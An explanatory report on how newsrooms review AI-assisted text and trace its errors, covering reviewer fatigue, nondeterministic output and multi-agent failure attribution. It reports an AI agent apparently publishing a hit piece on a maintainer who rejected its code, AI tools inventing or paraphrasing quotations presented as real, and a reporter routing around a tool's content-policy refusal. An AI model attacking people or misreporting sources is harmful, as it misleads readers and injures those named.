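The evidence of fatigue in newsrooms comes from testimony. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, told the Reuters Institute that staff get tired because they have to check AI-assisted work in minute detail, including material they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing.

Experiments with other people don't settle how much fatigue contributes to reviewers' errors. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to judge whether news texts were genuine and whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants' accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30. But the median participant judged only 12 texts, so few people reached the point of decline. The paper also reports 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people, or about two each, which is inconsistent with its stated minimum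 of five per person.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no clear fatigue effect among people who had to spot AI-assisted writing. Their choices hardly changed across the first, middle and last thirds of a session. Neither experiment involved comparing a text with its source, which takes more effort than giving an impression of the text.

There is much better evidence that people miss things they rarely see, although it comes from searching images instead of reading text. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in a simulated baggage check, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. One cause may be that people who have answered "nothing here" many times start giving that answer too quickly.

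Even trained professionals miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers when the images were part of the normal workload.

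Reviewers may also miss errors when a tool is good. At Bergens Tidende, the development editor said that hallucinations almost never occur in the AI summaries. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in an image search when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. Readers go through a text in order and may behave differently, but an editor who hasn't found an invented fact in months has little reason to expect one.

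A more accurate tool still lets fewer errors reach readers, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose a tool makes 10 serious errors in every 100 summaries and reviewers miss 20% of them, so 2 get through. A better tool makes only 1 per 100, but reviewers miss 40% because errors are so rare, so an average of 0.4 get through. Readers see one-fifth as many errors, although the tool makes only one-tenth as many.

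Time pressure also makes people less accurate, but it doesn't necessarily make them trust AI more. In Shaw and Nave's second study, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they got 32.6% right, while participants with no time limit got 46.9% right. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about equally often with a time limit (72.3%) and without one (74.6%). Editors in a hurry may miss more errors simply because they have less time to compare a draft with its source.

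*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research that found people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort. An editor on deadline may do the same when ten minutes with a recording could delay the story. The evidence on whether extra time helps is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, slower workers missed fewer errors but also marked more correct figures as wrong.

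### The Poilievre quotation and other published cases

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times published an article that presented an AI tool's summary as a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. In the false quotation, he called politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the article attributed the remarks to a speech in March and appeared in print on page A7. The Times corrected the online version on 1 May, using quotations from a speech Poilievre had given in April.

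The part of the Times's note that Futurism quotes doesn't explain why the reporter didn't check the tool's output, or state whether any editor asked for the source. The reporter may have trusted the tool, been in a hurry, or mistaken a summary for a transcript. A good summary of a politician's views sounds like something the politician would say, so even an editor who knew Canadian politics well might have seen nothing odd. Comparing the quotation with the speech would have revealed the error.

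Many other AI scandals in journalism have a different cause. Tobitt's list of cases for the trade publication Press Gazette includes opinion articles by outside contributors who used AI without telling the editors. The Financial Times bans AI from the writing process, but learned after publication that the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann had used it to condense a column. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under the name of an author who didn't exist, and became suspicious when the invoice had a different name on it.

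Those editors thought they were reading a person's work, so automation bias can't explain why they approved the articles. Reading more carefully might not have helped them identify the AI text, since participants in Loth and colleagues' study couldn't reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. To prevent such cases, a newsroom has to ask contributors how they work and verify that they exist.

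A text isn't necessarily wrong because its author used AI without disclosing it. The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying it expressed a genuine opinion. Tobitt mentions no factual error in that column or in Hausmann's. Readers usually can't tell these cases apart, because newspapers rarely mention AI. Russell and colleagues examined 100 newspaper articles that their detector had flagged as AI-written, and only five disclosed AI use.

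The list also includes outright deception by Brown Brothers Media, a company that published large numbers of AI-generated articles under the names of invented writers. A better review step would not have prevented this, because the company had chosen to publish this way. Newsrooms can learn about inattention from cases such as the Poilievre quotation instead. But the list can't show how often reviewers fail, because it omits the errors they caught and those nobody has noticed.

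### Remedies and their evidence

Scroll limits how much AI-assisted output each staff member must check, but Raghu did not say what the limit is or report any results. Such a limit is a sensible precaution if reviewers say they are tired, and it may also give them more time for each text. The experiments on fatigue are too weak to use for setting the limit, and a rested editor can still trust the tool too much. A newsroom could find a suitable limit by comparing how many errors its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

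**Planting test errors.** An editor could slip known errors into some drafts to keep reviewers alert, and remove them before publication. The best evidence comes from image searches and isn't very encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce the low-prevalence effect in seven ways, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. They then found more of the rare targets, but also raised more false alarms.

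Occasional planted cases may help less. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they didn't improve detection compared with having two people screen the images. The benefit of seeing an error can also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who had just seen an AI agent fail visibly dealt with 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one planted error a week won't keep reviewers alert.

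This evidence supports a short practice session before a shift, with many faulty drafts and immediate answers, more than it supports planting rare errors in real drafts. Practice would also avoid the risk of publishing a planted error, but reviewers would probably then question more correct sentences, which takes time. Planted errors are still useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch, even if they don't make reviewers more attentive.

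**Making reviewers open the source.** Veronika Macurova Krizova, who leads responsible AI at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute that it is easy not to open the source excerpts an AI tool cites. An editing system could block a summary from publication until someone has opened its source. In the Poilievre case, anyone who searched the speech for the quotation would not have found it.

The software can record a click, but not whether anyone read the document. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study had the source in front of them and still missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. A link directly to the relevant passage may help more than a compulsory click, because it makes checking easier, and people rely on AI less when checking is easy.

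Reviewers may also miss errors because they see the AI's answer before working on the task themselves. Research cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had to work on the task first, although this took more effort. An editor could note the main points of a source before reading the AI's summary, for example. But many people won't choose to work this way. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), where people checked articles based on data, nine participants let an AI tool go first and then confirmed its results by hand, while six began by hand. Participants who knew less about data were more willing to leave the checking to the AI, although they were probably less able to notice its mistakes.

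Extra work can also discourage reviewers from reporting errors. Beck and colleagues required some workers to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. Those workers marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more real errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A newsroom that wants reviewers to flag doubtful sentences should let them do so without finding the right answer first.

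A story's author already knows what the text should say, so having them check it should help most with the errors that outsiders find hardest to spot. Bergens Tidende's low error estimate fits this, but it comes from the newsroom itself.

The Sacramento Bee's reporters missed the confused sentence in the AI version of their own Swalwell story. CJR reports that evening roundups made with the same tool have also mixed up the days of the week, an error that is easy to check. A second reader may notice errors that the author misses. In Wang and colleagues' study, that reader was the editor, who hadn't written or performed the scripts, but the study counted only the problems that this editor noticed.

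## Why an error is hard to trace to its cause

An editor who learns of an error can correct the text in minutes. Preventing similar errors takes longer, because someone has to find out which step of the pipeline caused the first one. This fault tracing is hard because different faults can produce the same wrong text, and an LLM may not repeat a mistake when it is run again.

### One wrong quotation, seven possible causes

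Suppose a tool summarises a council meeting from the official minutes and an automatic transcript. The mayor said, "We will close the library only if we can't repair the roof." The published summary quotes the mayor as saying, "We will close the library." Any step could have dropped the condition.

| Step | What might have happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | The clerk left the condition out of the minutes | Work from the recording |
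| Transcription | Applause drowned out the second half of the sentence | Correct the transcript |
| Retrieval | The search program fetched an older meeting, where the mayor set no condition | Filter by date |
| Prompt | The instructions limited quotations to six words | Rewrite the instructions |
| Model | The model shortened the sentence, although nothing in the prompt told it to | Check quotations automatically, or change the model |
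| Later software | A program cut the text to fit a phone screen and closed the quotation marks | Fix the program |
| Human edit | A sub-editor trimmed the quotation | Talk to the sub-editor |

The summary looks the same in all seven cases, but fixing one fault usually doesn't fix the others. A new prompt, for example, can't supply words that the transcript never contained. An engineer therefore learns very little from an error report that gives only the wrong sentence.

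People still name a cause after seeing only the text. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* reports interviews with 16 media professionals. One, an editorial manager at a German public broadcaster, had received an AI draft that got lost in technical details, which the manager called "obviously a prompt error". The manager may have been right, but a model can also produce such a draft from a good prompt, and no one can tell which happened from the draft alone.

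### Two disputed causes

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. An AI agent had apparently written a blog post attacking him for rejecting its code. The Ars Technica article quoted sentences that Shambaugh had never written. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, one of them, about the blurred line between "human intent and machine output", appears nowhere on his blog.

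Shambaugh, the man who was misquoted, offered the first diagnosis in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He noted that his blog blocks AI programs, and guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page. This would be a retrieval fault in the table's terms.

Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* quotes a different account by Benj Edwards, one of the article's two writers. Edwards was adding material from a new post by Shambaugh to an existing draft, and tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages word for word. The tool rejected the post under its content policy because the post described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. According to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated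 Quotes*, Edwards said he was working from bed with a fever and ended up with a paraphrase instead of Shambaugh's words. The paraphrases ran as quotations, and Ars Technica retracted the article and dismissed Edwards.

In Shambaugh's account, ChatGPT never had the text. The obvious fix would be to give the chatbot the text, but Edwards says he had pasted it in. His account is more credible because he did the work, but it rests on his own statement. The editor's note said only that an AI tool had generated the quotations. A log from the extraction tool wouldn't have settled much either, since it would show a rejected request but not what happened next in ChatGPT.

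The errors in One Sheet, a newsletter from the American site Mediaite, may not have come from AI, although they raised suspicions that an AI tool was hallucinating. One Sheet summarises other media newsletters for subscribers. Semafor found that One Sheet had credited several facts and quotations to the wrong outlets in its first four months, and the newsletter Status accused it of inventing a quotation.

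One Sheet's author, Colby Hall, said his use of AI was limited, mainly to copy-editing and organising. He traced the errors to his notes, a spreadsheet covering dozens of newsletters, with columns for source, writer, topic, angle, summary and takeaway. In the latest Status case, he had typed his own misreading into the notes as if Status had published it. Mediaite's editor-in-chief, who said Hall insisted that sloppiness was to blame, suspended him pending further investigation.

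At least one of the errors fits this explanation well. One Sheet credited Politico's Dasha Burns with an observation that Brian Stelter of CNN had made, and credited Stelter with one that came from The Washington Post. Names shifted by one row in a spreadsheet would produce this pattern, and so would a model that mixed up neighbouring items in its prompt. To tell which was the cause, an investigator would need the spreadsheet's edit history and whatever Hall gave the AI tool.

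### Why the same request gives different text

In both cases, people were the main witnesses to what had happened. Engineers would rather rerun the tool and watch, but this is difficult with LLMs.

One reason is that most tools choose each word partly at random from the likely options. Suppose a tool is summarizing a mayor's statement, and the next word has a 60% probability of being "said", 30% "warned" and 10% "admitted". If the tool picks in those proportions, about one summary in ten will use "admitted". A setting called temperature controls how often the tool picks less likely words. At zero, it always picks the most likely word.

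*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small models by sending them the same prompts many times. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Accuracy can change along with the wording. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) scored how well models supported medical claims with word-for-word quotations. In three rounds with identical settings, GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7. If an engineer had rewritten the prompt after the first round, they might have wrongly attributed the improvement to the new prompt.

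A model's output can vary between identical requests even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should make it repeatable. In the drift experiment, GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at that setting, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts.

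*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes a model's varying answers to the same prompt to the changing load on the servers. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the size of the batch affects the order in which the machine adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result slightly. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The difference rarely matters, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards. A wrong word in a summary can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

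According to *M-GATE* (2026), setting the temperature to zero still greatly reduces the variation, because outputs then differ only in the few places where two options are almost equally likely. Some reasoning models don't accept the setting, though. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at settings that should have made them identical. Repeatable output isn't always the most accurate, either. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware, and temperature zero gave the best accuracy in only 60% of them.

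Longer material makes summaries less repeatable. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) had models summarise the same conversation ten times with the same prompt. Every call gave a different summary, and the summaries varied more in length and content as the conversation grew. So a summary of a three-hour meeting should be harder to reproduce than one of a press release.

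Small changes in the prompt add to the variation. In the drift experiment, rewording prompts at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, a German broadcast journalist reported that differently framed questions had produced opposing answers, each supported by sources from the same outlet. An engineer who retypes a reporter's prompt from memory may therefore not reproduce the error.

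The model itself may also have changed since the error. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers sent hourly test requests to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach a supplier's model. In a little over four months, they identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. They inferred the changes from shifts in the models' word probabilities because they couldn't look inside the services. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives examples of faults on the supplier's side, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests and a fault that inserted stray characters into the output.

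Finally, journalists may use tools and prompts that no engineer in the newsroom knows about. The German editorial manager sometimes used a personal AI assistant because the broadcaster's own tool didn't cover every need. Another interviewee, who worked in China, found that an assistant's research on a topic "consisted entirely of my own previous coverage". A colleague who asked another tool the same question would probably have received a different answer. The interviews can't show how often such private set-ups cause errors, but they are unlikely to be rare, since most journalists use AI tools.

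### How many runs it takes to see an error

To study a rare error, an engineer first has to make it happen again. If it appears in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error appears in 2% of runs, an engineer needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). One who tries only ten times has an 18% chance and may conclude that the editor imagined the problem.

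| Share of runs with the error | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If someone spends 30 seconds checking each output, 149 runs take about 75 minutes. A text search can check for a wrong quotation, but a person has to read every version to check for misleading emphasis.

The calculation assumes that every run is equally likely to fail, which is often untrue. A tool that gets 2% of summaries wrong may fail at random on any document, or it may fail every time on two-column meeting minutes, which make up 2% of its input. In the second case, replaying the saved document once reproduces the error, but 149 runs on a document in another format would not, so it makes sense to start with the document that failed.

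### Tracing the fault

A newsroom can trace an error to its cause only if its pipeline saved the necessary records before anyone knew there was a problem. These records include the source files, the transcript, the documents the search program fetched, the full prompt the model received, the model's name and date, the settings, the output of every step, and the published text.

An error is harder to trace without the inputs that led to it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to find the step that caused the failure in each of 220 failed runs of AI agent systems. The model named the right step about 30% of the time when it had full logs, which included each step's inputs and a description of the system, and about 17% of the time when it had only the outputs. A chatbot's conversation window can also show less than a full log, because it may leave out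 instructions added by the supplier or the newsroom.

The engineer first looks for the earliest saved output that contains the wrong words. If the transcript already reads "We will close the library", the engineer doesn't need to test the model. If the model's output has the full sentence and the published text doesn't, later software or an editor cut it. Comparing two saved texts takes a minute and may be enough to find where the error began.

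Suppose instead that the transcript and the minutes are correct, and the condition first disappears in the model's output. The engineer replays the step 100 times with the saved inputs, then replaces one thing at a time with a version known to be good. The results might look like this:

| What the engineer changed | Wrong quotation in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| A hand-checked transcript | 11 |
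| Only the minutes of this meeting | 0 |
| The original documents, with the meeting's date in the prompt | 2 |

The transcript isn't the cause, since the difference between 12 and 11 is no more than chance. The search program had fetched the minutes of two meetings, and the model sometimes quoted the wrong ones. Removing the older minutes solves the problem, and telling the model which date to use nearly solves it, so in that sense the retrieval and the prompt are both causes. The engineer would probably fix the retrieval, because a date filter works the same way every time.

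In a test reported in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, researchers asked three AI systems about figures from a German investigation that anyone could read online. Two systems didn't find the figures and the third gave wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the web address, all three answered correctly. The systems could read and report the figures once they had the page, so the fault lay in the search.

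The engineer also has to repeat the test enough times to tell whether a change fixed the error or the error was absent by chance. Suppose an error appeared in 2% of runs and, after a change to the prompt, does not appear in 20 runs. That would happen 67% of the time even if the change had done nothing. With 149 error-free runs, the probability falls to 5%. Confirming a partial improvement takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, the engineer would need about 2,300 runs of each version.

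### What stays with the supplier

A newsroom that rents a model can save everything it sends and receives, but not the model itself. If the supplier has withdrawn the version that made the error, nobody outside the supplier can rerun that version.

A model's behaviour can change even if its name doesn't. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that a supplier can change how it runs a model while the service keeps the same dated label, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The supplier does not regard this as replacing the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model described in official documents may not be the one customers are using.

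Some of the missing details are specific to the moment the error occurred. To repeat a random choice exactly, an engineer needs the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random picks. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) studied software that removes patients' details from medical notes. It used Amazon's Bedrock service, whose interface had no seed setting. The researchers set the temperature to zero and sent identical inputs five times, but the results still varied for reasons they couldn't control. A newsroom also can't find out which other requests were processed in the same batch as its own.

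Rerunning the tool on the saved document therefore tests today's service, which may differ from the one that made the error. If 300 runs produce no wrong quotation, the error may be very rare or the supplier may have changed something. The newsroom can't tell which, and an error that disappeared because of a supplier's change can return without warning.

A newsroom can avoid most of this difficulty by running a downloadable model on its own machines, where it keeps the model file and the seed, if it uses one. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that prevents batch size from affecting the output, all 1,000 of its runs produced the same text. But the newsroom then has to maintain the model itself, and it still can't trace an error that a reporter made with a personal ChatGPT account, because only the reporter and the supplier have a record of that conversation.

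### Finding the failing step among several agents

Some newsrooms have begun to connect several AI agents, as Mediahuis did with its writing and checking agents. When such a system fails, the log may contain dozens of steps in which agents pass material back and forth, so researchers have tried using a model to read the log and find the fault.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set up the standard test, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They gathered 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer questions, often by searching the web. For each run, three experts identified the "decisive error", the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

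An error is hard to trace partly because the step held responsible depends on how responsibility is defined. Suppose the writing agent at Mediahuis invents a quotation and the checking agent passes it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the writing agent made the decisive error, because without the invention there would have been nothing to catch. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the story could still have been corrected until that agent passed it. An engineer needs the first answer to reduce inventions and the second to improve the checker.

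The best results in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Three studies from late 2026 did much better on the step:

- Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked newer models to find it.
- Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, worked backwards from the visible failure. Their program picked up to four suspect steps, and a model judged whether correcting each one would have saved the run.
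- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, cut the log down to steps linked by handoffs between agents or by repeated numbers and phrases, then asked a model once. They also used a harder test called LongRCA, with 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps.

| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Their own 220 runs, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
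| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| | Who&When, long logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all logs | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The short logs have about nine steps, so random guessing finds the faulty step 19% of the time. On the long logs, guessing succeeds about 4% of the time, so a score of 33% to 36% is well above chance. But even the best method misses the step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones. On LongRCA, Luo and colleagues' method came within five steps of the faulty one 36% of the time. An engineer who read its answer and the five steps on either side would still miss the fault in nearly two out of three cases.

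Luo and colleagues told the model the correct final answer in Who&When but not in LongRCA, which may account for some of the gap between the two. A newsroom tracing a known error would usually have the correct answer. It could also use replay, which raised Chen and colleagues' step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Errors are easier to trace in simpler systems. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which uses a newer version of the test called Who&When Pro, excludes single-agent runs because methods for finding the fault in them are already near their performance ceiling. This is encouraging for a newsroom whose tool has one model and a few fixed steps. However, Who&When and Chen and colleagues' test use web research and programming tasks, so the figures may not apply to reporting errors such as misquoting a mayor.

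Zheng and colleagues also found that models may contain more information about a failure than they give in their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal numbers that a model produces while reading a log. The small model Qwen 7B named the right step in 12.7% of short logs when asked directly, while the probe found it in 47.6%. The probe needs access to those internal numbers, so a newsroom can't use it on a model it reaches only through a supplier's service.

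### Errors that no single text shows

All these methods start from a text that someone knows to be wrong. James Fletcher's example from the BBC, a translation tool that favours male pronouns, may not produce such a text. Finnish uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". If an article mentions a doctor without giving a name, "he" is a defensible translation, so an editor who reads it has no error to report.

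A bias shows up only in how often a tool makes a particular choice, and estimates of that rate from small samples are imprecise. Suppose a tool should choose "he" half the time but does so 52% of the time. With 100 texts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, too large to detect the 2-point difference. With 10,000 texts, it is about 1 point, so the bias is fairly clear.

The engineer then can't replay one faulty run, and has to rerun the whole batch with one step changed and compare the shares. The result may show that the model isn't the cause. If the newsroom's original articles name mostly male doctors, a faithful translation will contain more men than women, and fixing the imbalance means changing whom reporters interview.

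Omissions can also stay hidden until someone compares many versions. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* describes a test in which models rewrote 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. Two to four pieces of information in each original were listed as essential. The rewritten versions kept the main idea of every article but only about 75% of the essential information. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this by about 5 percentage points, so the prompt was at most a small part of the cause. The omissions also differed between audiences. When Gemini rewrote an article for specialists and for people still learning the language, about a third of the essential points that appeared in either version were missing from the other.

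## What engineers and journalists do not know about each other's work

To stop an error from recurring, a journalist has to notice it and describe it usefully, and an engineer has to understand why it matters. Each needs some knowledge of the other's work, and few people in newsrooms have trained in both fields. *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 survey of more than 2,700 newsroom employees in 130 countries. Only 5% had a degree in a technology-related field, and only 9% of the technologists working in newsrooms had one in journalism or communications. The survey predates LLMs, but Xiao and colleagues found little newer data.

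### Five Chinese news organisations

The same researchers did the fullest study so far of how the two groups work together. They interviewed 17 journalists, six AI engineers and three data annotators, who label the examples that AI models learn from. Nine of these 26 people, including three engineers, then took part in three workshops. They all worked for leading Chinese news organisations and had at least a year's experience working with the other group, so the knowledge gap may be wider at newspapers where reporters never meet an engineer.

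A project usually began when a senior journalist asked for a tool, such as one to analyse audience opinion, but was vague about how it should work. The engineers then designed it with little input from journalists. One journalist said their newsroom had deliberately reduced journalists' involvement in design, because people without technical expertise make mistakes when they try to lead experts. Engineers had little say in what a tool was for, and one complained of joining projects only after editors had made the key decisions.

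The two groups also meant different things by the same words, such as "accuracy". One journalist said accuracy includes interpreting the facts properly as well as getting them right. To an engineer, accuracy is usually a number, such as the 93% of test posts that the Washington Post's model classified the same way a journalist did. A draft can have every name and figure correct and still give a false account, as in the council example.

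Journalists rarely explained what a good output would look like, so the engineers used measures from computer science instead, such as accuracy and speed. One journalist received an analysis that counted positive, neutral and negative audience comments. It met the request, but the journalist couldn't see how the counts would help anyone write a story.

The engineers didn't learn why their tools had disappointed people until the researchers brought them together with journalists. They had suspected a problem, but no journalist had told them what it was. The paper attributes this discovery to all six engineers, although only three attended the workshops, so it is unclear how the other three found out. One engineer refused to take the blame for tools that fell short of journalistic standards, and said the fault lay in communication between the two groups.

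### The request for fairness

One of the engineers, called T3 in the paper, described a journalist who wanted a tool to "enhance news fairness". T3 asked whether this meant equal representation or avoiding biased language, both of which software can measure at least roughly. The journalist replied, "Just make sure it's fair", so T3 had to guess what the journalist meant.

The paper doesn't describe the resulting tool, but an invented example shows what such measures would miss. Suppose a program checks two articles about tenants who accuse their landlord of evicting them illegally. It counts each side's quotations and looks for loaded words.

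| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations from tenants | 5 | 3 |
| Quotations from the landlord | 1 | 3 |
| Loaded words | 1 ("ruthless", in a tenant's quotation) | 0 |
| Program's verdict | Unfair | Fair |
| Did the reporter put the accusation to the landlord? | Yes, and the landlord denied it | No, the quotations come from an old interview about rents |
| Editor's likely verdict | Fair | Unfair |

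An editor would care most about whether the landlord had a chance to answer the accusation. The text of article B may not show that the reporter never called, so a program can't find this fault by counting quotations or words. In article A, the loaded word is the tenant's, and removing it would make the report less faithful.

T3's question was still a good one, because the journalist could have rejected both definitions and explained why. If the journalist had said that anyone the paper accuses must be able to reply, T3 could have built a tool that lists the accusations in a draft and asks the reporter when they put each one to the accused. This would help prevent one common kind of unfairness, though it wouldn't measure fairness.

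A journalist asked another engineer to reduce "selective exposure", readers' tendency to choose articles that fit their existing views. The engineer built a program that recommended more varied articles. The journalist was dissatisfied because they wanted readers to engage with different perspectives, not just see more random recommendations. Variety is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether readers have considered an opposing view.

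A newsroom can't simply borrow a definition of fairness, either. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) cites Komatsu and colleagues' argument that "accuracy" and "fairness" get their meaning only within an editorial community. If that is right, a supplier that sells the same fairness score to many newsrooms will disappoint some of them.

### How the gap lets errors through

Xiao and colleagues mostly studied tools that disappointed journalists and did not count published errors. But the same gaps in knowledge can weaken human review.

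Journalists may not know which errors to expect. One journalist in the study said that editing AI-generated text was fundamentally no different from editing a junior reporter's work. The comparison is partly right, since both need fact-checking. But a junior reporter who hasn't received a document will normally say so, while the tool at Berlingske made up quotations from an article it had never received. An editor who treats the tool like a junior reporter may never check whether it had the source.

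*They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (Cifliku and Heuer, 2026) reports both caution and trust among 21 local journalists interviewed in western Germany in the summer of 2025. Ten raised AI's errors and hallucinations as a concern. Yet one said they wouldn't need an explanation of each step the AI took and would trust it as they trusted their laptop, without knowing how it worked. The researchers sought journalists without technical expertise, so the interviews can't show how common such trust is.

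A general warning that AI makes mistakes does little to help an editor find them. An editor who knows that a summary tool tends to put paraphrases in quotation marks can check each quotation against the source. An editor told only that AI "hallucinates" doesn't know which sentences to suspect, and on deadline will probably check the names and numbers and let a plausible quotation through.

Engineers may not recognise an editorial fault. Suppose a mayor says, "I can't promise we'll find the money for the library," and a summary quotes the mayor as saying, "We may not be able to afford the library." A program that compares the meaning of the two sentences would probably pass the summary, and so might an engineer who read both. An editor would consider the quotation false because the mayor didn't say those words. Ars Technica retracted an article and dismissed a reporter because the article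 presented paraphrases as quotations.

This mistake can also distort the tool's test results. If the engineer counts such sentences as correct, they won't appear in the measured error rate, and the newsroom will think the tool is safer than it is. None of the studies here documents this exact failure, but an engineer who relies on general measures of accuracy has little reason to look for it.

Finally, each group may not know what information the other needs to act. An editor who finds a misquotation can correct it and move on, but an engineer needs the source, the prompt and the original output to trace the fault. Journalists need to know which outputs to check more carefully. Journalists in China found technology companies' product reports hard to understand, so they struggled to give useful feedback.

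Rank can also keep people quiet. One Chinese engineer described an unspoken rule that journalists know best, and hesitated to suggest better solutions. The data annotators had even less influence. Nobody had ever consulted them about problems in the data, and one had no idea what she was labelling. If an annotator notices that a category makes no sense but has nobody to tell, the model will learn from the bad labels.

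### London and the Associated Press

*A Question of Design* (Gutierrez Lopez, Porlezza and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers and journalists got on better at the BBC. The study covered 22 people at the BBC and The Times in London between September 2019 and April 2020. Five were technologists, all at the BBC, and two of them were former journalists. One technologist said their team chose models that complied better with the BBC's values, even though those models scored lower on technical measures. Editors also spent periods working in the data science team.

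The BBC's engineers had more trouble getting journalists to use their tools. Journalists wanted to know why they needed a new system, and few had time to learn one. One would rather have an "idiot's guide" than leave the rota for a two-hour training session.

The London study also shows how an engineer can rely on checks that may not happen. A BBC research lead said that his team built tools to do a specific job and left judgements such as impartiality to journalists. He expected journalists who used Google Translate to double-check the translation. This division of work is sensible if they do, but a journalist who trusts the machine as they would a laptop might not check.

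The study may give too favourable a picture of the BBC. The five engineers had senior or strategic roles and were describing their own work, and Google's news programme funded the research. The study also took place before newsrooms had ChatGPT, so the journalists had less experience of fluent text with hidden errors.

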